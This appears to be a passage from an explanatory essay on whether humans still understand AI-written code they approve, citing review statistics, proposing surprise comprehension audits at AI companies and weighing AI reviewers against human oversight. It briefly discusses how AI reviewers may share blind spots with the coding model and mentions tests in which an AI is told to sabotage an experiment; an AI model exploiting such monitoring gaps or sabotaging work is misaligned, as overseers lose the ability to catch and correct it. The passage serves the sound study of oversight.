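### When does approval stop carrying a judgement?

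An approval is informative only if the reviewer would have rejected bad work. Suppose one change in ten is bad, and a reviewer who reads the changes catches 70% of the bad ones and rejects no good ones. About 3% of the approved changes will then be bad. If the reviewer approves everything unread, 10% will be bad, although the company's records show a human approval in both cases.

Records of approvals are therefore not enough to tell whether people are still exercising judgement. Comments are slightly better evidence, because someone who comments has usually read at least part of the change. But someone who approves without commenting may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may have already raised everything worth mentioning.

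*Comprehension Audits* reports an analysis of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. The same number of comments spread over 2.83 times as much code would have reduced the rate to 35%. So the open-source reviewers, like those in the company, may be doing about as much close reading as before, while the amount of code has grown.

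Whether a human reviews a change seems to depend more on how many changes the contributor makes than on whether AI wrote it. In the open-source projects, pull requests with signs of AI use were about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave every contributor equal weight. In the company, AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other work by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. Review was rarest for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those pull requests, compared with about half for such accounts in early 2024.

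*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a more worrying pattern in open source. Most pull requests that a person and an AI had produced together were closed without any explicit review. About two thirds (67.5%) came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and these went through faster and with less scrutiny than changes from a project's core members. For work by humans alone, the pattern reversed and outsiders waited longer. The lighter scrutiny and faster handling could be reasonable if outsiders used AI mainly for small, safe changes, but the paper leaves the kinds of task involved to future research.

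### Asking people to explain their work

A more direct way to find out whether people understand what they approve is to ask them. *Comprehension Audits* proposes doing this at the leading AI companies. An audit would work roughly as follows:

1. Independent auditors who know the company's systems choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study it without telling the people responsible.
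2. Those people get short notice of a meeting, so that they have little time to catch up on things they should already know.
3. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until the people responsible have repaired the gap in their understanding.

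A team that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. No individual would be punished, since that would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

The standard is demanding but reasonable. Somebody in the group must thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the important parts of the code behave. Nobody has to have read every line, or to explain why a neural network gives a particular answer, because nobody in the field knows that. Sumner could probably have answered many of an auditor's questions, because he had chosen the approach, knew the original program and remembered what had gone wrong.

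As with the random checks in the rewinding method, the number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding the one dangerous project that nobody understands. To find that project, auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as a large change that received hardly any comments.

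Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company, and few outsiders have the necessary expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise covers testing whether staff understand the work. An auditor who depends on the company's goodwill for access might also hesitate to fail an important project just before its release.

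### Tested reviewers or human understanding?

Someone could object that the audits protect a habit people could safely give up. Programmers used to write the detailed instructions a processor follows. Now they write in languages such as Rust, and a program called a compiler produces those instructions, which few people ever read. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses this analogy in discussing how automation could improve oversight. People can build more complicated software because they don't have to think about every instruction.

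On this view, a person needs good evidence that the AI reviewers work but doesn't need to repeat their reviews. Developers can collect this evidence by planting known faults in a sample of code and counting how many the reviewers find. Chan and colleagues also propose testing the company's oversight by telling an AI to sabotage an experiment. Chatrath and colleagues propose a procedure that rules out using an agent if none of the arrangements for human review makes it reliable enough. AI reviewers can also read everything, which people at the company no longer do. Chan and colleagues add that agents leave extensive records, and that people can monitor the agents continuously in a way no employee would accept.

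This makes a good case for using AI reviewers, and the flat rate of undone changes at the company supports it a little. The comparison with compilers is weaker. A compiler has an exact definition of what it must do, and it treats the same input the same way every time. An AI reviewer has to work out what somebody wanted, and it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. Tests with planted faults measure performance only on the kinds of fault that people thought to plant, which might not have included a missing line like the one that disappeared from Bun's Rust version.

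*Comprehension Audits* takes the opposite view, that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that review to be adequate. Chan and colleagues say oversight has two parts, understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. They say people who stop working directly with code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise an error. Those people might then still be able to stop or correct the agents, but no longer know when to do so.

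Supervising from a higher level doesn't restore that knowledge. A manager who reads summaries of reviews knows what the reviewers thought worth reporting, but can't tell what they overlooked. If she asks another copy of the model, she gets another summary. *Comprehension Audits* quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world".

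The Bun project gives some support to both sides. Sumner relied on AI reviewers for nearly all of a million lines of code, after checking that they were finding real problems. But he could check them because he had spent years writing the program being translated. An engineer who had only directed agents might not have found a long comment suspicious.

It is unclear where future overseers will get that kind of experience. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited in *Comprehension Audits*, ran randomised experiments on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. This doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have, but staff change jobs, and their successors have to learn the systems they take over. *Comprehension Audits* suggests that when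 the only expert on an important system leaves, the people who want to keep changing it should have about two months to show that they understand it.
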